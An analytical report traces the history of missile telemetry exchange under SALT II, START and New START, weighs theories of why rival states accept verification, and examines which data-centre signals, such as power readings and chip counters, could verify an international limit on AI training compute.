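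Under New START, inspectors could directly check how many warheads a missile carried. At a missile base, the hosts had to tell them the number on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check. They could do this up to ten times a year. Under START, an inspected missile only had to have no more warheads than the number attributed to its type. New START also gave every missile a serial number and required an updated database every six months.

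The bureau's explanation was correct but a little circular. Telemetry had become unnecessary because the negotiators had decided not to limit the things it measured. Those things still mattered to military planners. In the example, Russia might add two warheads to each of its 100 missiles, 200 in all, if it left the treaty, and telemetry would help the Americans judge whether the missiles could carry that many or even more.

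The United States had its own reason not to restrict this spare capacity, since it planned to load its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry. The Senate committee described the capacity as a hedge against technical failure or worse relations with Russia, and noted that the Russians had been very sensitive about it during the talks.

According to the committee, both governments also wanted to avoid disclosing telemetry from missile defence systems, or telemetry about the features that help a re-entry vehicle get past them, and they ended up with a "largely discretionary" exchange. Because there were no relevant limits, both sides could cut the exchange to protect these secrets.

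### Russia's objections

By 2010 Russia considered START's telemetry rules burdensome and unequal, according to Collina's *New START Near "Finish Line," Timing Unclear* in the American magazine *Arms Control Today*. Russia was developing new missiles such as the mobile RS-24, while the United States was only rebuilding existing ones such as the Trident D-5. In the Russian view, as Collina summarised it, this meant the Americans had no telemetry to report.

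Taken literally, the complaint was wrong, because START covered tests of old missiles too and the Americans had been handing over their tapes. But it had merit, because two sides could exchange the same number of tapes and one could still learn much more than the other. A recording from a new missile can reveal a design that outsiders know little about, while another recording from a Trident adds little to the ones Russia already had.

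Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, linked the issue to missile defence. On 29 December 2009, he told journalists in Vladivostok that Russia would build new offensive weapons to offset a future American defence. He then proposed a trade. The United States "should give us all the information about the missile defense", and Russia would provide "some information about offensive weapons", according to an AP report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue*.

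Putin's terms were lopsided, "all" in return for "some", and it was unclear whether he was announcing a new negotiating position or testing the reaction. AP's *Putin urges US to share missile defence data* (2009) took the remarks as a sign of difficulty in the talks. The remarks also showed that Putin was still shaping foreign policy, although the constitution gave that job to President Dmitry Medvedev.

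Russia had already received some data connected with American missile defence. START's telemetry rules applied to any rocket that used the first stage of a missile covered by the treaty, and the United States used old first stages from such missiles to launch targets for its missile defence tests. By the time START expired, the United States had broadcast unencrypted telemetry and supplied tapes from 17 launches of targets and satellites connected with missile defence. None of these launches was of an interceptor, the missile that shoots down the target, because no American interceptor used a first stage that START covered.

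Even so, the launches were sensitive, because target telemetry can show what kinds of attack the United States is preparing to stop. General Patrick O'Reilly, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the committee that START had covered one of his main targets, the LV-2, because it used the first stage of the retired Trident I. New START did not cover it, and he welcomed the extra freedom this gave him to collect and process telemetry. Putin's trade would have extended the exchange to the interceptor data the Americans were determined to keep secret. The negotiators instead let both sides disclose less.

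The United States and Russia reached the compromise in early 2010. James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, flew to Moscow in mid-January to work on telemetry and other verification problems. Obama and Medvedev approved a deal in principle by telephone on 27 January. American newspapers then published accounts that seemed to contradict each other. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had agreed to share flight-test data, while McClatchy reported that the United States had agreed to drop the ban on encryption.

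Collina's sources told him that both reports were partly correct, because the United States had wanted open access, Russia had wanted to deny it, and the leaders had compromised. Sergey Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, gave a similar account in public on 17 February, saying that Russia was offering some exchange of data and some removal of encryption, and that the negotiators would work out the details. The final annex fits both newspaper reports, since it required open broadcasts on the launches a side might offer for exchange and permitted encryption on the others.

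The statements by Putin and Kislyak are direct evidence of what Russia asked for, but both men were bargaining when they made them. The statements do not show whether Russia cared more about protecting its new missiles or gaining leverage over missile defence.

### The argument in the Senate

The Obama administration was also under pressure at home to keep START's telemetry rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours arms control, wrote in a blog post during the talks that the pressure came mostly from Republican senators. The post argued that verification rules should follow from a treaty's limits, so a treaty that dropped the limits on throw-weight could manage with simpler telemetry rules. It conceded that American intelligence agencies would probably prefer to keep the exchange. It quoted a congressional colleague who said both governments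 were "very short on people who remember" how to design such rules.

The post accused Senator Jon Kyl and his allies of trying to score political points, saying Republicans had cared little about verification under President George W. Bush. The accusation had some basis. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification rules of its own and relied on START's, and in 2006 his administration initially maintained that few of START's measures were still needed. But senators had no duty to share that view, and the Moscow Treaty had been able to rely on START's telemetry exchange, which had since expired.

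Outside the Senate, the Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that the new treaty's verification rules should be at least as comprehensive as START's, and perhaps more so. But the two treaties did not limit the same things, so critics who held New START to that standard needed to show which of its limits the United States could not check without telemetry.

The Senate committee worried about giving away too much telemetry as well as receiving too little. It recommended that, before ratification, the president certify that the treaty did not require the United States to share telemetry from missile defence launches. It also proposed restrictions on sharing telemetry from conventional prompt global strike, a plan for long-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and asked for an annual report on how far either side had encrypted its telemetry and how useful the exchange had been. The Senate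 approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Could a tester hide its new missiles?

Because each country chose which of its own tests to disclose, it could easily avoid revealing anything new. If Russia launched ten missiles in a year and expected to hand over one recording, the treaty allowed it to broadcast one test of an old missile openly and encrypt the other nine, including every test of the RS-24.

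Russia had to decide before each launch whether it might offer the recording, but the commission did not settle how many launches the exchange would cover until the following year. To be ready for an exchange of five, Russia would have had to leave at least five launches unencrypted, and the Americans could have listened to all of them. However, Russia could refuse any number above one, so it needed to leave only one launch unencrypted.

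The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that the Russian telemetry would have to be "meaningful", and it hoped to obtain such data by bargaining. By the time the commission met, each side would know which of the other's tests interested it most, and the two governments were free to make a political agreement to exchange data on particular launches. The committee's proposed restriction on conventional strike telemetry would still have let the United States offer that telemetry in return for data from a Russian system that was new since START.

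This depended on Russia wanting what the United States was willing to trade. The committee expected the Russians to ask for telemetry on interceptors or conventional strike weapons, because the Americans were unlikely to test a new ICBM in the coming decade. It opposed any obligation to provide data on interceptors and wanted strict conditions on data about conventional strike weapons.

The administration's argument about the limits is a better defence of the treaty. New START did not restrict new types, throw-weight or the number of warheads released in a test, so Russia could not use an encrypted test of the RS-24 to hide a breach of any such rule. This addresses the fear that Russia would use encryption to cheat, but not the loss of information about what Russia was building, which START's tapes had provided.

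### One launch a year

The two countries prepared for the exchange in much the same way as they had under START. According to State Department slides on the treaty's first months, each had demonstrated its recordings and playback equipment to the other. The annex required these demonstrations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, which meant by early August 2011.

In its first decision, on 7 February 2012, the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed that each side would provide telemetry on one launch conducted between 5 February 2011, when the treaty entered into force, and the end of that year. It chose the same number for each year from 2012 to 2018, deciding the following February for the launches of 2012 to 2014 and the following April for those of 2015 to 2018. The eight decisions covered eight launches on each side, out of the 40 that the ceiling would have permitted.

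The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, immediately attacked the first decision. It said American negotiators had given in to Russia again, and that exchanging data on a single launch destroyed any value the exchange might have had for transparency. The decisions do not show which side preferred a low number. Both governments had to agree on the number of launches, and it had to be the same for each, so either could keep it low, and even zero would have been legal. The United States also had secrets of its own to protect.

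The criticism of the exchange's value is stronger. One recording can reveal a good deal about a missile, but comparing two tests of the same missile is more reliable, and a country could prevent that comparison by handing over recordings of a different type each year. The decisions give the number of launches but not the types of missile, so they don't show whether Russia handed over anything of interest.

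Both countries met New START's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018 while exchanging little telemetry. This is only modest evidence that the treaty could work without much telemetry, because the Senate committee had expected Russia's forces to shrink for economic reasons with or without a treaty.

### Suspension and expiry

The treaty's other verification measures broke down first. In August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American inspection. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty commission planned for November in Egypt, and later refused to set a new date. The Arms Control Association, a private American group, reported that Moscow blamed American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could no longer certify that Russia was complying.

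Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and formally notified the United States a week later. The United States replied in March that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was still bound. It proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, but Russia promptly refused.

This also stopped the telemetry exchange. By then the rules gave the two sides 120 days from the start of each year to discuss the previous year's launches, so the deadline for the 2022 launches was the end of April 2023. Russia withdrew from the process two months before that.

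The State Department (2023) announced on 1 June that the United States would not provide telemetry on its own launches, explaining that the treaty required both sides to agree on the number of launches within the commission. On the same day, the United States stopped sending some treaty notifications, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers. The two steps differed legally, though Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023) presented both as retaliation. The treaty required the notifications, which the United States withheld as what it called a lawful countermeasure, but it did not require any telemetry until the two sides had agreed on a number.

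The United States and Russia exchanged no telemetry in 2024. In its report on that year, the State Department found that Russia had violated its duty to discuss the 2023 launches and agree on how many of them to exchange telemetry for. It could not accuse Russia of withholding particular recordings, because none were due without an agreed number.

If New START had required the telemetry exchange automatically, as START did, the breach would have been easier to state, but Russia probably still wouldn't have handed over any tapes. It also stopped providing notifications and twice-yearly data updates, which it owed without any annual agreement.

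The report is also evidence of how much the telemetry had mattered. The State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. It was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. It listed the lost measures that would have helped: the data updates, inspections and notifications. Telemetry was not on the list, which is consistent with what the Obama administration had said in 2010.

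Russia proposed on 22 September 2025 that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond. The proposal concerned the limits on weapons, so accepting it would not by itself have restored inspections or the exchange of recordings.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its telemetry annex, its commission and its ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means lapsed with it. Neither country now has a duty under New START to broadcast a missile test openly or hand over a recording. The exchange would resume only if the countries volunteered the data or signed a new agreement.

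## When do rival states agree to expose sensitive technical signals?

SALT II set a conditional rule for telemetry, START provided for a nearly complete exchange, and New START reduced this to one recording a year from each side. The two sides have exchanged none since 2023. Telemetry could reveal much the same secrets throughout, so its sensitivity alone cannot explain these changes.

### Enough openness, but not too much

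In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They use this to explain why rivals race to build arms when they could agree on the outcome they expect and save the money. Arms races are usually attributed to each rival's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why states so often refuse the inspections that can dispel this fear.

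A deal that relies on the inspected state's cooperation is therefore possible only if

*τ*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ

Here *τ* is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and it rises as the inspected state opens up. *τ*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating. *τ*ₘₐₓ is the chance of detection at the greatest safe level of openness. Beyond that level, the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building more weapons, than keep the deal.

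The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance each year of producing a new weapon, which would leave the cheater 100 units better off than if it were caught. A year's work costs 2 units, and the deal is worth 40. Ignoring the discount on future gains:

- Expected gain from a year of cheating: 10% × 100 − 2 = 8
- Chance of losing the deal that would make cheating pointless: 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

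The programme succeeds in 10% of years, and the new weapon then reveals the cheating. Monitoring must account for the other ten percentage points by catching about 11% of failed attempts. If the weapon were worth 200 units, monitoring would have to catch 39% of failed attempts. If the openness needed to catch more than 30% were dangerous, a deal would be possible in the first case but not in the second.

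Coe and Vaynman define the maximum as the highest *τ* that satisfies

1 + *δE* + [*δ*(*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*) − *k*] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − *δ*)

The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, where *δ* is the weight each side gives to the next period. *E* is what the monitoring state could gain by exploiting its access, and it grows with openness. The square brackets contain what the inspected state could gain by shutting out the monitors and arming. The inspected state loses *k* by making the attempt, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt succeeds, the state gets *N*, the value of being newly armed. If it fails, the state gets *C*, the value of having no deal. The 1 at the start stands for the current period, which the two sides have already divided. If the two states' possible gains add up to more than the total value in dispute, no settlement can satisfy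 both.

When openness carries no military risk, *E* does not grow and a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A deal needs no cooperation from the inspected state if the monitoring state can already see enough. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and their examples include the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. An open deal requires help from the inspected state, which may admit inspectors, hand over information or not conceal what it is doing. By this definition, the SALT II clause and the START tapes were both forms of openness, and the tapes were a much greater one.

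A state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and anything inspectors learned about his security could have helped. American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Soviet encryption raised the same kind of suspicion in the 1980s, although the Americans also had other evidence against the SS-25.

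Better technology can sometimes provide more assurance without much extra risk. Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes how the 1987 INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage and came from the same Soviet factory. Opening every canister would have revealed far too much about the SS-25 to American inspectors, so American engineers developed a scanner that measured the second stage through the canister wall. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. START's rules on interpretive data similarly gave the Americans every number but explanations for only some of them.

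The model fits the telemetry dispute badly in one respect, because it assumes that both sides know how much the monitoring state can see on its own. In the dispute over the SS-25, the Americans refused to reveal this, so neither government could have calculated the minimum for the other.

### Telling missiles from space rockets

The type of technology affects both sides of the inequality. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two relevant features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. If the two uses look alike, the monitoring state needs to see more, which raises *τ*ₘᵢₙ. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.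 Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many unrelated secrets, which lowers *τ*ₘₐₓ.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into 29 cases, because some technologies changed category. Five cases were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, among them cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. They call this combination a "dead zone" and found only one agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall there too, but this is a forecast, since their cases exclude technologies that are only components, such as microprocessors.

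Long-range missiles since 1970 are one of only two cases in the easiest category, because they can be distinguished from space rockets and are used for only a few tasks. They were harder to distinguish in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as ICBMs. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart, because ICBMs had moved into silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites.

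Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence estimate attributed it to differences between the rockets. Both accounts are probably right, because even a distinctive silo helps a rival identify the rocket only if the rival can photograph it.

This work helps explain why missile treaties were possible, but it cannot explain why the telemetry rules kept changing, because the missiles stayed in the same category from 1970 to 2020. It also measures integration for a whole technology, although a single signal can be more or less sensitive than the technology as a whole. For example, the acceleration trace gives information about a missile's accuracy as well as its throw-weight.

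### Five explanations and four outcomes

The Cold War cases that Coe and Vaynman examine in detail are the failed freeze, SALT I and the INF Treaty. The telemetry agreements are not among them, so they are a useful test of Coe and Vaynman's theory and of four other explanations that the records suggest.

| Explanation | SALT II, 1979 | START, 1991 | New START, 2010 | Suspension, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
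| What the limits required | Partly fits: several limits needed telemetry, but the rule was weak | Fits: throw-weight and warhead limits needed it | Partly fits: explains the cut, but not why an exchange survived | Does not fit: the limits were unchanged |
| Political relations | Partly fits: relations were worsening, but encryption began earlier | Fits | Does not fit: the exchange shrank in a fairly good period | Fits |
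| Symmetry of exposure | Fits: the Soviets had more to lose | Partly fits: the duties were equal, the gains probably were not | Fits: Russia called the old exchange unequal | Does not fit: the terms were unchanged |
| Demands for ratification | Partly fits: explains American pressure, but not the weak result | Little evidence | Fits: senators wanted telemetry | Does not apply |
| Rival could already intercept the signal | Does not fit: interception gave a reason to encrypt | Partly fits: the tapes added less to what the Americans had | Does not fit: both sides could still listen | Does not fit: nothing relevant had changed |

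What each treaty limited explains more about how much telemetry the two sides agreed to share than any other factor. Verifying START's throw-weight cap and warhead-counting rules required a great deal of telemetry, and New START dropped both provisions along with most of the exchange. But SALT II also limited throw-weight, and the Soviets promised far less access to telemetry in that treaty than in START.

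New START poses the opposite problem, because the parties kept exchanging telemetry after they no longer needed it for verification. None of the treaty's limits depended on telemetry, so verification did not require sharing it. Coe and Vaynman's condition permits an exchange in that situation but gives no reason to expect one.

Negotiators choose a treaty's limits with verification in mind, so the limits are not an independent cause either. The 1964 proposal would have limited missiles, while SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count. In 2010 both governments wanted to protect missile defence secrets, and a treaty without throw-weight limits made that easier. The limits affect the demand for signals, but a wish to hide signals can have just as much influence on which limits are chosen.

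**Political relations** explain the two extreme cases better than the ones in between. Gorbachev and Bush agreed to the full exchange as the Cold War was ending. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended New START's transparency arrangements one year after it invaded Ukraine.

The years in between fit the pattern less well. In 2010 Obama and Medvedev were on fairly good terms, but they agreed to a much smaller telemetry exchange than START's, which had just expired. The START exchange had stayed in force through the 2008 war in Georgia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two sides still agreed to share telemetry from one launch each for that year and for each of the next four. In early 2021, with relations poor, they extended the whole treaty for five years without conditions, although some American experts had wanted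 a shorter extension, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* by CSBA, a defence research group in Washington.

Good relations may matter mainly for starting an exchange. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before verification design can make a difference. That would explain why an existing exchange could survive a period of poor relations, and why nobody has negotiated a replacement since 2023.

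A change of leader may also change a government's view of its own secrets. In August 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev told the Politburo that inspections of Soviet forces in Europe would reveal their weakness and disorganisation. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". This suggests how *τ*ₘₐₓ can rise without any change in the technology, although the discussion was not about telemetry. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book similarly argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

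Two countries can accept the same duty and expose very different amounts of information. In a 1951 report, the CIA compared what each side might learn from inspections, including what it called "collateral" information. It expected the United States to gain more of this because Soviet society was so closed, but thought the Soviets would gain heavily in atomic research. A similar imbalance helps explain Soviet resistance in 1978 to a ban on encryption, since Soviet ships could already collect most of what the ban would have given Moscow.

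But the imbalance still existed in 1991, when Moscow accepted much more exposure, and Russia raised the issue again during the New START talks. Symmetry therefore seems to affect how hard a government bargains more than whether it agrees.

Wan, Miars and colleagues give symmetry a larger role in *Trust but Quantify*. They scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, and START came first with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84. They attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This is an interpretation of the ranking, because none of the six variables in their score measures symmetry. The score also seems to miss most of the reduction in telemetry exchange, since the two treaties are less than two points apart even though New START kept very little of START's exchange.

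The need for Senate approval explains some American demands very well, including Turner and Vance's pressure over encryption in 1978. The Senate was also the most likely source of pressure to keep a telemetry exchange in New START. After senators approved the treaty, the annual number of exchanges stayed at one, as one would expect if the exchange was partly a concession to them. American intelligence agencies probably wanted Russian telemetry too, so the Senate may not have been the only reason for the exchange.

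Senate ratification cannot explain what Moscow was willing to give, and it played no part in the 2023 suspension. Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is a separate cause. They argue that if openness carried no risk, both governments could accept whatever monitoring would satisfy the most suspicious senator. This argument works well for SALT II but not for New START, where some senators wanted telemetry that was not needed to verify the treaty's limits.

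A June post from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, takes the opposite view and calls domestic politics "the binding constraint". But the post mostly discusses whether anyone at home will pay to keep an agreement once a government has made it, not why the government agreed to expose anything.

**Interception.** A country might not mind handing over a signal that its rival already receives. This may have made START a little easier for the Soviets to accept, since the Americans could already collect adequate telemetry. In the 1970s, though, successful interception gave the Soviets a reason to encrypt.

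Telemetry is easier to hide than the warships and silos in Coe and Vaynman's closed deals. Hiding a battleship is very expensive, but a country testing a missile can hide its telemetry by installing an encryption device. Without a rule against this, a rival that can read the signals today may be unable to read them next year. Interception ability also does not explain the later changes, since both countries could still listen for signals in 2010 and 2023.

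None of the five explanations fits all four outcomes. The limits probably had the most influence on how much telemetry the two sides exchanged, and the collapse of relations explains why they stopped. Pressure from the Senate and the intelligence agencies is the most plausible reason New START kept any exchange. Each of these explanations can be restated in Coe and Vaynman's terms as a change in either the minimum or the maximum threshold. But without an independent measure of the two thresholds, their account can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact.

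### Evidence from other treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817 that covers many states besides the superpowers. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the collection, which was first released in 2024, extended in 2025, and now contains 128 agreements. Nearly 40% of them have no oversight, according to a September post from the centre (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

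Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference and seven bans on concealment. All seventeen were in bilateral agreements. The parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspected each other, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation about half the time. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, likewise found that the number of parties was the best predictor of the type of inspection, but they used data from the same centre, so their finding is not independent confirmation.

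A promise not to hide telemetry signals is worth most to a country that can collect them, and during the Cold War few countries could do so as well as the superpowers. Two states with good satellites and listening posts could each expect to benefit. In a treaty with a hundred parties, most would be promising to expose their signals to a few powerful members while collecting very little themselves.

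But the count cannot show that treaties included these clauses because they had only two parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues name the ABM Treaty, SALT I, INF and START as examples, all between the United States and the Soviet Union. Negotiators reused wording from one treaty to the next, so the ten clauses represent far fewer than ten separate decisions. The total also depends on how the centre classified each provision, and it does not prove that no multilateral treaty contains such a clause.

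A database of agreements also leaves out failed talks. If a multilateral conference considered a ban on concealment and rejected it, that would be useful evidence about when states protect their signals, but it would not appear among the 99 mechanisms. A count of clauses also doesn't show whether anyone obeyed them. The bans on concealment in SALT I and START count as one clause each, although only START also required open broadcasts and tapes.

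### One pair of rivals

The telemetry record covers one pair of rivals and four outcomes, and the outcomes are not independent. American negotiators had the SS-25 dispute in mind when they negotiated START, and the two governments had exchanged telemetry tapes for fifteen years by the time they negotiated New START.

Between 1985 and 1991, the Soviet Union got a new leader, relations with the United States improved, Moscow accepted inspectors, and the negotiators agreed on limits that required more telemetry to verify. Any of these changes could have helped produce the telemetry exchange. Their effects are hard to separate because no other pair of superpowers went through only one of them.

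The best comparison is within New START, because the limits and telemetry rules stayed largely the same while relations got much worse. The two sides kept exchanging telemetry after 2014 and stopped in 2023, which suggests that the exchange ended because Russia turned against the treaty's verification as a whole, and not because of hostility alone. This is weak evidence about whether hostility has smaller effects, because the two sides were already exchanging data on only one launch a year and could not have reduced that number without ending the exchange.

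## What signals from AI computing would play the part of telemetry?

No known signal from a data centre would help a rival check a limit on training runs the way telemetry helped it check a missile's throw-weight. A rival can estimate from outside how much computing a site could do, but it needs the host's help to learn what the chips actually did. The records that would show this also contain the host's most valuable secrets.

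Suppose two states agree to limit each training run to 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A domestic US rule is a partial precedent. From October 2023 to January 2025, it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). But the companies reported on themselves, whereas under a treaty a rival state would have to check the figure.

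| Signal | Needs the host's help? | What it shows about the limit | Collateral information | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and heat | No | A large data centre exists | Location, layout | Routine for nuclear sites |
| Power supply | Not for a rough estimate | How much computing is possible | Capacity of the site and grid | Coarse |
| Chip purchases | No | How many chips are available | Suppliers, budgets | Misses chips made at home |
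| Detailed power readings | Yes | Whether chips are training and, loosely, how much | Possibly the model's design | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Chip counters | Yes | Whether chips are training | Little about content | Tests on nine types of chip |
| Network traffic | Yes, inside the site | Which chips work together | Users' topics, the model in use | Weak for telling training from other work |
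| Workload logs | Yes | Nearly everything, including FLOP | Model, data and code | Only as good as the logs |
| Commitments with selective checks | Yes | Whether a declared run is true | Little, if the system works | Designs and some tested parts |

### What a rival can see from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from thousands of chips. Customs and bank records may show large purchases. Each method has gaps, because a state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power plant or make its own chips. The paper lists these methods and their precedents in other fields but does not test them on hidden data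 centres.

These signals reveal fairly little collateral information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think the location of a data centre is much less sensitive than a record of its work. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

To illustrate how far outside observation can go, suppose a rival correctly estimates that a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that they ran for 90 days. Chips never reach their full speed in practice, so the rival assumes 40% utilisation.

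- Speed: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 40% = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- Time: 90 days = about 7.8 million seconds
- Total: about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This total is just over the limit. But if utilisation is somewhere between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶. It crosses the legal limit between 38% and 39% utilisation, and no satellite can measure utilisation that precisely. Unknown thrust caused a similar problem for throw-weight estimates.

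The rival would also have to know that all the chips worked on a single training run, because two separate runs of 1.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP would both be legal, as would three months of answering customers' questions. Outside observation is more useful for ruling sites out. For example, a site with 20,000 of these chips could not reach the limit in 90 days even at full speed.

### Why the missing data are inside the workload

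The amount of computing in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data it processes. Engineers measure size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a standard language model, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is roughly:

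FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the limit. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) A verifier who knew the parameter and token counts would not need to guess the utilisation.

Developers often keep these numbers secret, and an operator who disclosed them would prove nothing without also showing the training code, the data and saved copies of the model. Baker and colleagues describe the model's parameters and algorithms as an AI company's core intellectual property. A telemetry tape helped a rival work out how a missile performed, but a rival with a complete training record would have the model itself and could run it.

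### Measuring power instead

A verifier could try to avoid these secrets by measuring electricity. Every calculation uses energy, and an inspector can attach a meter to a cable without relying on the operator's software.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained 17 openly available language models, ran the finished models (inference) or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. They then trained a classifier using some of the models and tested it on the others. It sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

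Training stood out mainly because the chip has to update the model's parameters. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. The classifier worked nearly as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, which suggests a simpler sensor might be enough.

They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference. An improved classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%. But all the traces came from one chip, and a government would have more time than two researchers to invent better disguises.

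The current can also reveal more than the treaty requires. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical emissions. An inspector's recordings might therefore help rival engineers copy a model.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and fitted the monitor only to the declared work, which was inference and idling. The monitor flagged anything that looked different. On a test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

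One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson tested one chip and a small model, not a run of that size.

The monitor also depends on a recording of permitted work made on the operator's own chips. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and later miss it, with no sign that anything is wrong. The inspector can test the monitor with known training, but this exposes only some of the failures.

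A single meter where power enters the building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for this pattern. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

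The strongest disguise tested escaped detection over a day in up to 13% of runs. In small-scale training, it also required 93 to 267% more computing to get the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

Detecting training does not show whether a run has passed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same three researchers studied the amount of computing in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), starting from a simple relation:

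*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

Here *P* is the power drawn, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy used per operation and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. The meter measures only *P*. The operator can change *r* by changing the number format, the data or the chip's voltage, so the same energy can support very different amounts of computing.

The researchers measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A deceptive schedule could hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. Under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

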